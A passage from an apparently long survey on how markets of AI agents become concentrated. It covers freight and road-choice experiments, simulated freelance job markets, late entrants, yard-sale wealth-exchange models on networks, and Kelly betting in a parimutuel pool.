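However, information about crowding can also cause crowding, because agents that learn at the same moment that one carrier is empty may all rush to it. The same problem occurs in computer systems where several dispatchers assign jobs to servers. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) explains that if every dispatcher picks the server with the shortest queue, they all overload the same one, and that less accurate information can improve performance. The freight market avoided this because agents chose one after another and the platform updated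 the remaining capacity after each load. If all the agents had chosen at the start of the day, they would have seen 20 empty carriers and probably made the same choice as before.

The same GPT model did badly without live updates in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), where 50 agents chose between two roads every day. A trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. With no traffic report, almost every agent switched roads each morning, and trips averaged 96 minutes. Reports of the previous day's travel times reduced this to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road reduced it to 64.

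The researchers then added a warning that many other drivers were likely to see the tip and switch. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. Any one of those agents could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people who got the same warning averaged 62 minutes, probably because some tended to follow the tip and others to avoid it.

Better reasoning didn't reliably solve the problem. It kept GPT-5.4 mini from getting stuck on one road, but the newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, all given the warning, the people learned to take the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. A company whose agent makes the same choices as everyone else's may therefore lose out to competitors who decide for themselves.

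### Remedies without a clear effect

The other three changes to the freight market made little difference. Keeping the list in a fixed order instead of shuffling it lowered the index by 0.04 on average, and showing each carrier's recent popularity lowered it by 0.02. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Showing popularity had a strong effect in Music Lab, where, unlike in the freight market, popular choices didn't become more expensive.

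Dividing the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini lowered the index from 0.46 to 0.41, though with so few runs the drop could be chance. The new figure is close to the average of the three vendors' separate results with 20 carriers, which were 0.43, 0.51 and at most 0.31. Diversity therefore seems to have brought no reduction in concentration beyond this averaging, probably because all three models tend to favour the same carrier.

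Ezaki and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the information a platform shows matters more than the choice of model. With all 20 carriers on the list and no information about remaining capacity, the Claude markets had an index of 0.31 or less, almost as low as the GPT markets that showed remaining capacity. Claude agents started with the same favourite but spread out more in the end, and nobody has tested why. This advantage might not last, since each shipper can change models at any time and vendors replace their models often. Allouah and colleagues found that moving from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to its official release substantially changed which products the agent bought.

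### First choices, loads and money

The index measures agents' first choices, which can differ greatly from how much freight each carrier gets. No carrier could take more than 70 of the roughly 800 tons that shippers sent each day, so its share of the freight couldn't exceed about 9%, even if all 50 agents ranked it first. If the market grew by adding more shippers and carriers of the same size, this maximum share would shrink towards zero, so a carrier could dominate first choices without becoming dominant in freight carried.

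A carrier's share of revenue has a higher limit because crowded carriers charge more. The maximum price was about one and a half times the average price paid, so the largest carrier could have earned up to roughly 15% of all revenue.

Crowding limits a popular carrier's share of the freight, but it can also greatly increase its profit. In the run described earlier, the favourite's share of first choices fell to 12%, or about six loads a day. These would weigh 96 tons on average, still more than any carrier could take, so the favourite was probably still full at the end of the month while charging the maximum price. A carrier's costs in this market are 60% of its starting price, so one that starts at 0.40 makes a profit of 0.16 per ton per unit of distance. At the maximum price, it makes 1.26, nearly eight times as much.

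The carriers in the simulation can't spend this profit on more trucks, and none of them enters or leaves the market. A real carrier earning so much would have good reason to expand, which would raise the limit on its share. Sellers of software can often expand at almost no cost, as the next section discusses.

Real carriers could also write descriptions designed to appeal to language models, which Ezaki and colleagues expect would increase concentration. Allouah and colleagues tested a similar strategy in their shopping experiments by having a seller's agent rewrite a product's description once. The product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was shopping.

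## Job markets in which one agent can do many jobs

The trucking companies in the freight market could carry only a few loads a day, however popular they were. A human freelancer has a similar limit, but software mostly doesn't. If a translation agent gets 10,000 requests at once, its owner can run 10,000 copies of it and pay only for the computing power. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) argue that one agent might therefore monopolise a job market, which no human worker could do. They point out that a few companies dominate many kinds of software, while makers of cars and furniture can't copy their products so cheaply. Agents also finish jobs faster than people, so their reputations form faster.

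### Small gaps in quality, large gaps in income

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why the best performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Clement (2002) summarises the answer in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*. Customers prefer the best performer they can get, because several mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one, and recordings let one performer serve everyone. Before the phonograph, a town's best singer might have been the best its people would ever hear, but recordings let them listen to Enrico Caruso.

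Suppose 1,000 customers each need one document translated. A translation by agent A is worth $10 to each of them, and one by agent B is worth $9. If each agent can do only 100 jobs, there are more than enough customers for both, so A charges $10 and earns $1,000, while B charges $9 and earns $900.

Now suppose both agents can do any number of jobs at no cost. Even if B charges almost nothing, customers prefer A at any price below about $1. A therefore charges just under $1, gets all 1,000 customers and earns almost $1,000, while B earns nothing.

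A is no richer than before, because B's offer keeps A's price down. A becomes a superstar only in a large market. With a million customers, it would earn almost $1 million. If B were exactly as good as A, neither would earn anything, like the earlier sellers without captive buyers. Agents are likely to be equally good if they run on only a few AI models, just as they are likely to have equal fitness in growing networks.

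Clement also describes a later model by the economists Boldrin and Levine, in which cheaper copying at first raises every performer's earnings at the same rate. Further improvements in copying push out the least efficient performers, and eventually the best one takes the whole market. Many agents doing well early on is therefore poor evidence that the market will stay that way.

Cheaper entry may not prevent concentration either. In *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, Catovic (2026) assumes that AI makes products cheaper to build but doesn't increase customers' total attention. If all that attention is worth $1 million and a product costs $10,000 to build, at most 100 builders can break even. At $1,000 per product, up to 1,000 can, but each earns a tenth as much on average. Catovic predicts that a few builders will get most of the revenue if products also differ in quality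 and customers prefer popular ones. Among US App Store publishers with any revenue, the top 1% get about 94% of the total, but they are a group of companies, not one dominant firm.

In the translation example, customers know which agent is better. Success in real markets is harder to explain, and Adler notes in *Stardom and Talent* (2005) that economists disagree about how success in the arts relates to talent. Clients usually can't judge a new agent before it has done some work, so they have to rely on reputation.

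### Bids, hidden skill and public reputation

Chiu and colleagues built a simulated freelance market called AI-Work. It resembles sites such as ClawGig, which opened in early 2026 and lets agents offer their services. In the standard version, the platform lists up to 16 jobs per round, divided among four types, with budgets of roughly $4 to $10. Each round, an agent either bids on up to five jobs or trains in one type of work.

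An agent has a hidden skill between 0 and 1 for each type of job. Every skill starts at 0.4, and a round of training closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so the first one raises it to 0.46. Nobody can observe skill directly, not even the agent itself. Clients see a separate public reputation for each type of job. The platform scores each bid as

reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4.

An agent with a reputation of 0.8 can therefore charge 2.8 times as much as one with a reputation of 0.4 and get the same score. Each job goes to the highest-scoring bidder, apart from a little random noise. If an agent wins more jobs than its cap allows, it keeps the ones it ranked highest, and the rest go to the next-best bidders.

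The agent gets the price it bid, however well it does the job. The quality of its work, which is close to its hidden skill, affects only its reputation. Under the standard settings, the reputation of an agent with a long record is based one third on its latest result, one third on all its earlier results and one third on the market's recent average.

Winning work can lead to more work because each job has a 10% chance of improving the agent's skill. A more skilled agent produces better results, which raise its reputation and help it win again. This effect is limited because reputation depends on the average quality of an agent's work, not the number of jobs it does. An agent that does many jobs without becoming more skilled therefore gains no advantage over an equally skilled rival.

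The rules also help losing agents catch up. An agent that bids and wins nothing automatically gets a round of training in the type of job it wanted most, and the platform publishes its new skill level as a benchmark score. Ten rounds of this training in one type of job would raise an agent's skill from 0.4 to 0.79. An agent that instead won three jobs of that type in each of the ten rounds would average at most about 0.56. Real clients rarely train the bidders they reject, so a real market could become more concentrated than AI-Work.

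### More types of job, less inequality

Chiu and colleagues first ran the market with 100 agents that acted at random. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. The agents had no strategy, so the inequality came from luck and the market's rules. In a separate test, the researchers raised the number of jobs an agent could do at a time from one to eight. Inequality rose sharply when there were few types of job but much less when there were many.

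Chiu and colleagues write that a single agent can dominate the entire market when there is only one type of job. The Gini coefficient doesn't show this. If one of 100 agents did all the work, the coefficient would be 0.99. A value of 0.70 could mean that 30 agents shared all the work equally and the other 70 got none. The paper doesn't report the top agent's share, which would show whether one agent dominated.

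The low figure for 64 types is also ambiguous, because low inequality across the whole market doesn't rule out monopolies within it. If a different agent monopolised each type of job and all types were worth the same, 64 agents would have equal incomes and 36 would have nothing. The Gini coefficient would be only 0.36, but clients would have no choice of supplier for any type of job.

The pattern also appeared with language-model agents, though the effect of adding more types was smaller:

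| Number of agents | Gini, 4 types of job | Gini, 16 types of job |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | not tested |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 128 | 0.66 | not tested |

Some of this inequality probably came from differences in ability. Half the agents had a prompt that told them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. In another experiment, where all agents ran on GPT-5, those with this prompt earned about 1.5 times the market share of those with standard prompts.

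The reason inequality rose with the number of agents is less clear. Chiu and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer jobs per agent, but they say they kept that ratio roughly constant. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because the maximum possible Gini coefficient increases from 0.88 with eight agents to 0.98 with 64.

### A tournament with a cap of three jobs

Chiu and colleagues then had eight language models, all now more than a year old, compete with two simple programs for 100 rounds. On average over ten runs, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B took 15.0% of all earnings and GPT-5 took 14.2%. If all ten competitors had earned the same amount, each would have had 10% and the HHI would have been 1,000. The ten average shares imply an HHI a little over 1,100, though individual runs were probably more concentrated.

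No agent could have become dominant in this tournament, because each could take only three of the roughly 13 jobs available in an average round, or about 23%. As with the freight carriers, this maximum share would shrink as the market grew.

The two leaders succeeded in different ways. GPT-OSS-120B won 93% of its bids by charging only 55% of the client's budget on average. GPT-5 charged 74% and concentrated more on particular types of job.

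Average reputation was a poor guide to earnings. A simple program that always bid on the jobs with the highest budgets averaged 3.33 stars out of five, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 3.34, but took only 5.2% of earnings. The program lost most of its bids, so much of its reputation probably came from the automatic training for losing bidders. Reputation in an agent's best type of job mattered more. This program and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest peak reputations, at 3.9 stars, and the lowest earnings.

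### When a rival arrives late

All the agents in the tournament started together, but *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a new model enters an established market. Ten simulated users asked factual questions and chose which model should answer each one. They favoured models that had answered them correctly before, but occasionally tried others. There were no prices or public ratings, and a model could answer any number of questions.

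Six models competed for the first 500 questions, and a seventh joined for the next 500. The newcomer was Qwen3 in one market and DeepSeek V3.2 in the other. When the researchers gave every model the same questions, Qwen3 had the best score and DeepSeek V3.2 had a middling one.

| Share of questions | Before Qwen3 joined | After | Before DeepSeek joined | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | – | 36.0% | 51.6% | 57.8% |
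| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.0% | 11.6% | – | 12.0% |
| Other four models | 49.6% | 23.0% | 33.6% | 14.4% |
| HHI | 1,941 | 2,430 | 3,177 | 3,789 |

Qwen3 took the lead from Kimi, the second-best model, but Kimi's share didn't fall. Every point Qwen3 gained came from the weaker models. When DeepSeek joined the other market, the leader's share rose by six points, which also came from weaker models.

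Both markets became more concentrated even though they gained a competitor. The new arrivals may not have caused this, because users were still learning which models were best and might have moved towards the leaders anyway. Comparison with a market that nobody joined would have helped test this.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a newcomer to a concentrated market struggles to get a share that matches its quality. DeepSeek is a weak example because its 12.0% share was close to the 13.2% they call its "fair" share, which is proportional to its score on the questions. It was also slightly more than the 11.6% DeepSeek got in the other market, where it had been present from the start.

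An early start seems to have mattered more for Qwen3. It got 51.6% of its first 500 questions when it started with the others, but only 36.0% when it joined late. Quality determined which agent led in the end, though the size of the lead also depended on when the agents joined. But there were only ten users, and the results appear to come from one run of each market, so luck could explain some of the difference.

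Calling proportional shares "fair" is also questionable. If every model costs the same and can answer everyone, users who want correct answers should always ask the best one. A leader with more than its proportional share may be a superstar in Rosen's sense, and users may be better off as a result.

### Cutting the competition into parts

Separate types of job can divide a market into smaller contests. If a network links each pair of agents that compete for the same jobs, 100 agents that all do one type of job have 4,950 links. If the same agents spread out evenly over 64 types and each stays in one, they have only 36 links, because 36 types have two agents each and the other 28 have one.

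This limits how much of the whole market one agent can win. If all job types are worth the same, an agent that monopolises one of 64 types gets 1.6% of the total. Such an agent isn't dominant in the full sense if new types keep appearing as the economy grows, but it could keep 25% of the market indefinitely if the number of types stays at four.

In AI-Work, any agent may bid on any job, so no links are cut. Agents still stay apart because each has to build a separate reputation and can train in only one skill at a time. In one experiment with four agents and two types of job, Chiu and colleagues suddenly swapped the budgets of the two types. Agents with the strategic prompt moved more of their bids to the newly valuable type, but went back to their old type when established competitors beat them. Separate reputations can therefore protect a local leader from newcomers.

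If one agent were the best at every type of job, it would win all 64 contests and have the whole market, and adding more types wouldn't help its competitors. AI-Work leaves this possibility out, since all agents start with the same skill in every type and improve at one type at a time. But a new language model often improves at many tasks at once, and its copies can work on all of them at the same time.

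An agent with cheap computing power can also underbid its rivals on every type of job, even where its reputation is ordinary. Low prices helped GPT-OSS-120B win nearly all its bids, and with a higher cap it might have taken far more of the work.

Reputation could also carry over from one type of job to another. Clients who like a company's coding agent may trust its new translation agent before it has done any work, and a platform that shows one overall rating would encourage this. An agent could also act as a middleman, accepting every type of job and passing the work to specialists. It could earn a share of the payment for each job without being the best at any of them. Chiu and colleagues note that some marketplaces already let agents subcontract.

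Chiu and colleagues suggest that platforms prevent a monopoly by giving agents with lower reputations a better chance of getting work. This would sometimes give clients worse results, but it would help them discover good newcomers. A cap on simultaneous jobs would be simpler, but an owner could evade it by registering more agents.

Better testing of finished work might have mixed effects. Chiu and colleagues expect that if clients could check quality perfectly and at no cost, reputation would become unnecessary and agents would compete on price. An agent that was just lucky early on would lose its advantage. But in the translation example, the slightly better agent got all the work because clients knew exactly how good both agents were.

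Researchers could use AI-Work to test how much protection separate job types provide. They could remove the cap, give one agent a small advantage in all 64 skills, and measure its share of earnings overall and within each type. They could then give it the same advantage in only one skill. If its overall share stayed small only in the second case, the protection would depend on no agent being good at everything.

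## Random trade on complete and sparse networks

Agents in the previous section's job markets competed on skill, price and reputation. In the yard-sale model, agents are identical and trade at random, but one of them can still end up owning everything. Whether this happens depends on which agents can trade with each other.

### Fair bets that ruin most players

Anirban Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002. At each step, two agents meet and bet a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth on a fair coin flip, which leaves total wealth unchanged. The bet represents a pricing mistake. If a buyer pays $12 for something worth $10, $2 of wealth moves to the seller, and mistakes in either direction are equally likely.

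Suppose an agent with $100 keeps meeting much richer agents and stakes 20% of its own wealth on each bet. If it wins one bet and loses one, it ends with $96 in either order, passing through $120 or $80. The four equally likely results of two bets are $144, $96, $96 and $64. Their average is $100, so the bets are fair, but the agent is worse off in three cases out of four. Each further pair of one win and one loss costs it another 4%, and after 50 wins and 50 losses it has about $13. The average over all possible outcomes is still $100, because a few very unlikely winning runs bring in huge amounts.

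Both agents risk the same number of dollars, but that is a much smaller share of the richer agent's wealth, so the richer agent can survive a longer losing streak. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) compares the process to a random walk whose steps get shorter near zero. An agent that has lost nearly everything can stake only tiny amounts, so it takes a very long time to recover.

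The poorer agent can go broke even when the odds favor it. A formula in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel, 2012) implies that, with 20% stakes, the poorer agent has to win about 55% of its bets to keep its typical wealth from falling. If it wins 52%, it gains on average but still tends to go broke.

### Why one agent ends up with everything

On a complete network, where any two agents can trade, one agent almost certainly ends up with all the wealth. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof using the sum of squared wealth shares, which is the HHI with shares written as fractions.

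Suppose the poorer agent has a share x, the richer one has y, and they bet an amount ω. Afterwards they have either x + ω and y − ω or x − ω and y + ω. Averaged over the two results, the sum of their squares is

x² + y² + 2ω².

Each bet therefore raises the expected HHI by 2ω². For example, if two agents each hold half the wealth and bet 0.1, the HHI rises from 0.50 to 0.52 whoever wins.

The HHI can't exceed 1, so these increases can't add up to more than 1, and the stakes must shrink towards zero. On a complete network, every pair keeps meeting, and the stake is always the same fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. The stakes can shrink to zero only if the poorer member of every pair ends up with nothing, which means only one agent can have any money left.

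With fair bets, an agent's chance of ending up with all the wealth equals its starting share. Fair bets never change an agent's expected wealth, so an agent that starts with 30% of the total has an expected final share of 30%. Since it ends up with either everything or nothing, it must have a 30% chance of getting everything. Staking a smaller fraction doesn't change that chance.

The winner is a fully dominant agent, since it owns everything no matter how many agents there are. But if the agents start out equal, luck alone determines which one wins. With 1,000 agents, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

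The process is slow. Lee and Lee (2024), in *Scaling in local to global condensation of wealth on sparse networks*, estimate that it takes time proportional to the number of agents divided by the square of the fraction staked. With 1,000 agents and 10% stakes, it takes roughly 200,000 trades per agent. Few people will ever make that many, but software making 2,000 trades a day would reach that number in about 100 days.

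### When only linked agents can trade

If agents can trade only along links, the HHI still can't exceed 1, so the stakes between linked agents still shrink to zero. At least one member of each linked pair must therefore go broke, but two agents without a link can both stay rich.

Börgers and Greengard (2024), in *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases*, describe the result as local condensation, in which trade stops because each remaining rich agent has only trading partners who have no money. Three simulations on the same network ended with two, three and four rich agents. Their proof also covers bets that favour the richer agent, and some that slightly favour the poorer one.

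Suppose a star network has one hub linked to ten leaves that can't trade with each other, and all 11 agents start with one unit. If the hub still has money at the end, every leaf must be broke, so the hub has all 11 units. Otherwise it has nothing. Its expected wealth is still one unit, so its chance of ending with all 11 is 1/11.

Aldous, Lanoue and Salez (2014), in *The Compulsive Gambler Process*, study an all-or-nothing version of random trade. When two agents with money meet, they bet everything they have, and each wins with a probability proportional to its holdings. The hub has an even chance in its first bet. If it wins, it has two units against the next leaf's one, so its chance rises to 2/3. If it keeps winning, its chance rises to 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 in the tenth bet. The probability that the hub wins all ten bets is the product of these chances, which is 1/11.

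Half the time, the hub loses its first bet and is out. One leaf then has two units and the other nine keep one each. Overall, a leaf ends with some money about 80% of the time. The hub can win more than most leaves ever will, but it is so much more likely to go broke that its position gains it nothing on average.

Starting wealth does affect an agent's chance of ending up with everything. A hub that starts with 90 units, while each of ten leaves starts with one, has a 90% chance of ending up with all 100.

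These results depend on the bets being fair. In Krapivsky's *The Winner Takes It All* (2026), each game is a 50:50 contest regardless of what the players have won so far, and the loser drops out. The hub of the same star would have to win ten games in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. If the players also bet everything they had, the hub would risk ten units to win one in the last game.

Larger sparse networks follow the same pattern as the star. In simulations by Lee and Lee, an agent with k links had a probability of about 1/(k + 1) of ending up rich, and a rich agent had about k + 1 units.

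### Inequality without a dominant agent

Local condensation makes an economy extremely unequal without producing a dominant agent. For large random networks with an average of c links per agent, Aldous and colleagues show that a fraction 2/(2 + c) of agents keep some money in the all-or-nothing version. With ten links each, that is one agent in six. They also give the distribution of the survivors' fortunes, from which we can estimate the largest one:

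| Agents, with ten links each on average | Agents with money at the end | Largest share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 167 | About 3% | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | About 167,000 | About 0.007% | 0.91 |

The Gini coefficient is the same in both economies, but the richest agent's share shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

Adding links connects more rich agents to each other, so fewer survive. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel found that the number of survivors on random networks falls roughly in proportion to the average number of links, until only one is left on a complete network. However, they also found that if the odds favour the poorer agent almost enough to prevent condensation, a single agent can end up with nearly everything on any connected network, though this takes much longer.

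In *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution* by Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025), bets favour the richer agent. Without taxes, the richest agent's share of the wealth in this model is roughly proportional to the average number of links per agent divided by the number of agents. One agent can therefore become dominant only if agents can trade with some fixed fraction of the whole economy, however large it gets.

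In the earlier simulated markets with 10,000 sellers, ten links per buyer were enough to equalise almost all prices. Random trade needs far more links to make one agent dominant, so a network can have competitive prices without random trade producing a dominant agent.

### A little redistribution and a lot

Wealth that is stuck with locally rich agents can start moving through the network again if some of it flows from rich to poor. Lee and Lee replaced a small proportion of the bets with transfers in which one of the two agents, chosen at random, pays the other a fixed fraction of its own wealth.

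Suppose that fraction is 10%, and the two agents have 100 units and 1 unit. An ordinary bet moves 0.1 units in either direction. The new kind of transfer moves either 10 units from the rich agent to the poor one or 0.1 units the other way, so the poor agent gains about 5 units on average.

In one run with 97 agents and 200 links, only one transaction in a million was of this kind. Inequality grew for about 10,000 time units (each agent makes about two trades per unit on average), then barely changed until about 10 million. It then grew again, and by about 100 million one agent had almost everything.

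Redistribution increased inequality here because it let local fortunes move. When a rich agent pays a broke neighbour, the two can bet again. They keep betting until one of them has nearly all of their combined wealth, so the fortune either stays where it was or moves to the neighbour. Eventually two fortunes end up next to each other, and their owners bet until one has both. This repeats until only one fortune is left.

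That fortune also keeps moving, so no owner strictly meets the condition that a dominant agent's share must last. But a move takes about 20 million time units at this run's settings, so the owner would look permanent to anyone in the market.

Frequent redistribution has the opposite effect because it spreads wealth faster than the bets can concentrate it. The threshold is a proportion of redistributing transfers of about

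ε / N,

where ε is the fraction of wealth that changes hands in a transaction and N is the number of agents. With 10% stakes and 1,000 agents, this is one transaction in 10,000. Well below the threshold, one agent eventually gets almost everything, even on a sparse network. Well above it, no agent does.

If 1% of transactions redistribute wealth in this example, Lee and Lee's formula implies an HHI of about 0.011 (110 on the usual scale), so the richest agent can have at most about 10% of the total. With a million agents, the richest can have at most about 0.3%. The proportion of redistributing transactions needed to prevent dominance falls as the economy grows, so any fixed proportion is eventually enough.

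### Taxes on everyone and taxes on trades

A tax can redistribute wealth to all agents, not just trading partners. Börgers and Greengard point out that a flat wealth tax with equal payments to everyone prevents complete condensation, however low the rate, because each agent always has at least its latest payment. But one agent could still hold nearly all the wealth, particularly if bets favour the rich.

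Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti combined such a tax with better odds for the richer agent in each bet. The outcome depends on the ratio of the tax rate to the strength of the richer agent's advantage. On a large complete network, if this ratio is below 1, one agent's share of the wealth settles at about 1 minus the ratio, so a ratio of 0.25 gives a share of about 75%. If the ratio is above 1, no agent keeps a large share.

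On random networks, wealth condensed only locally, and even a very low tax caused a sudden drop in the richest agent's share. This seems to conflict with Lee and Lee's finding that a little redistribution helps one agent get everything. The results probably differ because Lee and Lee's transfers go only to neighbours, which lets a fortune move along the links, whereas the revenue from this tax goes to everyone. Rich agents' better odds may also keep fortunes in place, because a poor neighbour will rarely win one. Neither study tested these two explanations separately.

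The effect of a tax also depends on who pays it. Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti compared taxing agents at random with taxing only the two agents in each trade. In one version of the trade tax, the richest agent kept a clear advantage even at high rates, probably because agents with few links trade less and pay less tax but receive the same payments as everyone else. A marketplace that charged a commission on each sale and shared the money equally among its agents could have the same problem.

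### Growth and links that follow wealth

A sparse network protects against dominance only if rich agents continue to have few links. In Kohlrausch and Gonçalves's *Does a rising tide lift all boats?* (2026), 1,000 agents trade by the yard-sale rule on a network whose links form and break over time. The larger two agents' combined share of all wealth, the more likely they are to form a link and the less likely they are to lose one. Each agent's wealth also grows at a rate that varies randomly around an average.

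Poorer agents get some protection. Their chance of winning a bet is

1/2 + f × (difference in wealth / combined wealth).

If one agent has 90 units and the other has 10, the poorer one wins 58% of the time when f is 0.1 and 50.8% when f is 0.01.

When f was 0.01 and growth varied widely, one agent ended up with nearly all the wealth and most of the links, and the network came close to a star. That agent became the hub because it was already rich, whereas the central agent in a fixed star with equal starting wealth would probably have gone broke. This resembles the condensation of links described earlier, with wealth in place of fitness.

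Wealth still condensed when Kohlrausch and Gonçalves turned off trade and left only random growth, as long as growth varied enough between agents. Random percentage gains and losses have the same effect as repeated bets, since a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss also leaves an agent 4% poorer.

Stronger protection limited the concentration of wealth only when agents grew at fairly similar rates. With f at 0.1, the richest 1% held about 20% of the wealth if all agents grew at the same rate, but over 95% at the widest spread of growth rates reported for this group. Faster average growth reduced inequality somewhat, but it helped the poorest agents only when protection was strong.

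### How far random trade describes real markets

In the yard-sale model, every trade has a winner and a loser. Lux objects in *Emergent Statistical Wealth Distributions in Simple Monetary Exchange Models* that real trade is voluntary and that agents would have no reason to take part in such exchanges.

The objection is strong because ordinary trades usually benefit both sides. Suppose a seller values an item at $10 and a buyer values it at $14. At $12, each gains $2. If a mistake moves the price to $13, the seller gains $3 and the buyer gains $1, so both are still better off than if they hadn't traded. The yard-sale model fits this market only if mistakes are often larger than the gains from trade. It fits speculation better, because in the short run traders who buy and sell the same asset can gain only at each other's expense.

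The model also leaves out production. In a passage quoted in *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011), the economists Gallegati, Keen, Lux and Ormerod argue that models of pure exchange can't realistically describe how income arises in industrial economies. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel accept that new wealth would keep trade from stopping, but expect exchange to keep moving that wealth towards the rich. An AI agent's owner can also refill its budget, or stop it from trading after a run of losses.

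Condensation also depends on how stakes relate to wealth. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, describe an older family of models, including those with fixed-size bets, in which wealth settles into an exponential distribution on any network. The Gini coefficient is 0.5, and the richest of 1,000 agents has under 1% of the total. In the yard-sale model, the network affects who ends up with money because the stakes shrink as an agent gets poorer. Researchers should therefore check whether typical gains and losses in an agent market are proportional to the poorer trader's wealth before applying the model to it.

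Real economies are less concentrated than the model's end state. Greenberg and Gao list Gini coefficients for wealth in ten large economies around 2000, from 0.55 in China to 0.80 in the United States. Lee and Lee suggest that the real world may be at an intermediate stage of the process, partly because the distribution of world incomes since 1820 resembles the distribution of wealth in their model at that stage. This is weak evidence, since income isn't wealth and many other processes produce similar distributions.

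Data on who deals with whom provide a more direct test. Power, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2026), in *Social Network Structure, Wealth, and Wealth Inequality Across Cultures*, recorded the possessions and support networks of about 3,500 households in 46 mostly rural communities. In most communities, wealthier households had more links and wealthier partners. This is the opposite of local condensation, where rich agents' partners are all broke and agents with more links are less likely to be rich.

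Communities where poor households had weaker connections to wealthy ones were also more unequal, but inequality in the number of links was not consistently related to wealth inequality. The links in this study represent help such as loans, shared food and work, so they could differ from trading links. Power and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect.

For agent markets, the yard-sale model is most useful as a baseline because it shows how much concentration luck alone can produce. Real pricing mistakes are often not fair coin flips. In Project Deal, the stronger model consistently got better prices, and better information can also make an agent richer, as the next section describes. Researchers with a full record of a market's trades could randomly shuffle who won and lost each trade, keeping the same trading partners and the same stakes as a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth,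 and then recalculate everyone's final wealth. If the richest agent's real share was no larger than in most of the shuffled versions, its lead would not be evidence of skill.

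## A betting pool and a simulated town

Random trade can make one agent rich by luck. An agent that knows more than its rivals can get rich much faster, as long as it can keep betting its winnings. In 2026, researchers tested language-model agents in two economies where wealth carries over from round to round. In a betting pool, one of three agents had practically all the money after 40 rounds, but in a simulated town of 100 agents, the wealth ranking hardly changed in two weeks.

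### How much to bet

The theory behind the betting pool comes from Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are equally matched, so a winning bet doubles the stake. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything on every game.

If the wire is wrong 10% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler goes broke at the first wrong tip. Kelly's rule is to maximise the long-run growth rate instead. At even odds, this means staking the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, here 80% of the gambler's money. A correct tip then multiplies the money by 1.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2, so the growth rate per bet is

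0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368.

The gambler's money typically grows by about 45% per bet, since e^0.368 is about 1.45. The growth rate is 0.693 for a wire that is never wrong and 0.131 for one that is wrong 25% of the time.

Kelly proved that the best possible growth rate equals the amount of information the wire carries about each result. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A perfect report of a coin flip carries 0.693 nats, or one bit.

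### Three agents in one pool

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested this theory on agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. In each round, three hidden coin flips produce one of eight outcomes. Three agents each get a reading of the same coin. One agent's sensor is always right, another's is wrong 10% of the time, and the third's is wrong 25% of the time. The agents divide their money among the eight outcomes, and those who bet on the correct one share the whole pool in proportion to how much they bet on it. This is parimutuel betting, the system racetracks use. No bookmaker pays the winners, so one agent's gain is always another's loss.

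In such a pool, an agent following Kelly's rule divides its money in proportion to how likely each outcome is. The agent with the 10% sensor puts 0.9 of its money on outcomes that match its reading and 0.1 on the others. If all three agents start with one unit each, bet this way and have correct readings, they end the round with 1.13, 1.02 and 0.85 units, from the best sensor to the worst. If only the 10% sensor is wrong, they end with 1.62, 0.16 and 1.22 units, in the same order.

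Every unit staked on the correct outcome earns the same payout, so the payout cancels when we compare two agents. The difference between two agents' growth rates therefore equals the difference in their information, which Qian calls the gap law. For the two best sensors, the gap is 0.693 − 0.368 = 0.325 nats per round. Over 40 rounds that adds up to 13 nats, so the better-informed agent should end up with about e^13, or 440,000, times as much money.

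Counting errors gives the same answer. The 10% sensor is typically wrong four times in 40 rounds. Each error multiplies the leader's advantage by 10, and each of the other 36 rounds multiplies it by 1.11. If the agents start with equal wealth, the leader should have 99% of the money after about 15 rounds.

The gap is so large because of reinvestment. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. After 40 weeks at even odds, he would be $40 ahead with a perfect wire and typically $32 ahead with one that is wrong 10% of the time. The perfect wire would therefore win him 1.25 times as much, rather than the 440,000 times as much it would with reinvestment.

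In all five of Qian's runs, the agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the money. That agent dominated the pool, but its win doesn't confirm the exact growth rates, because it would also have won if the other agents had staked everything on their noisy readings and gone broke at their first errors.

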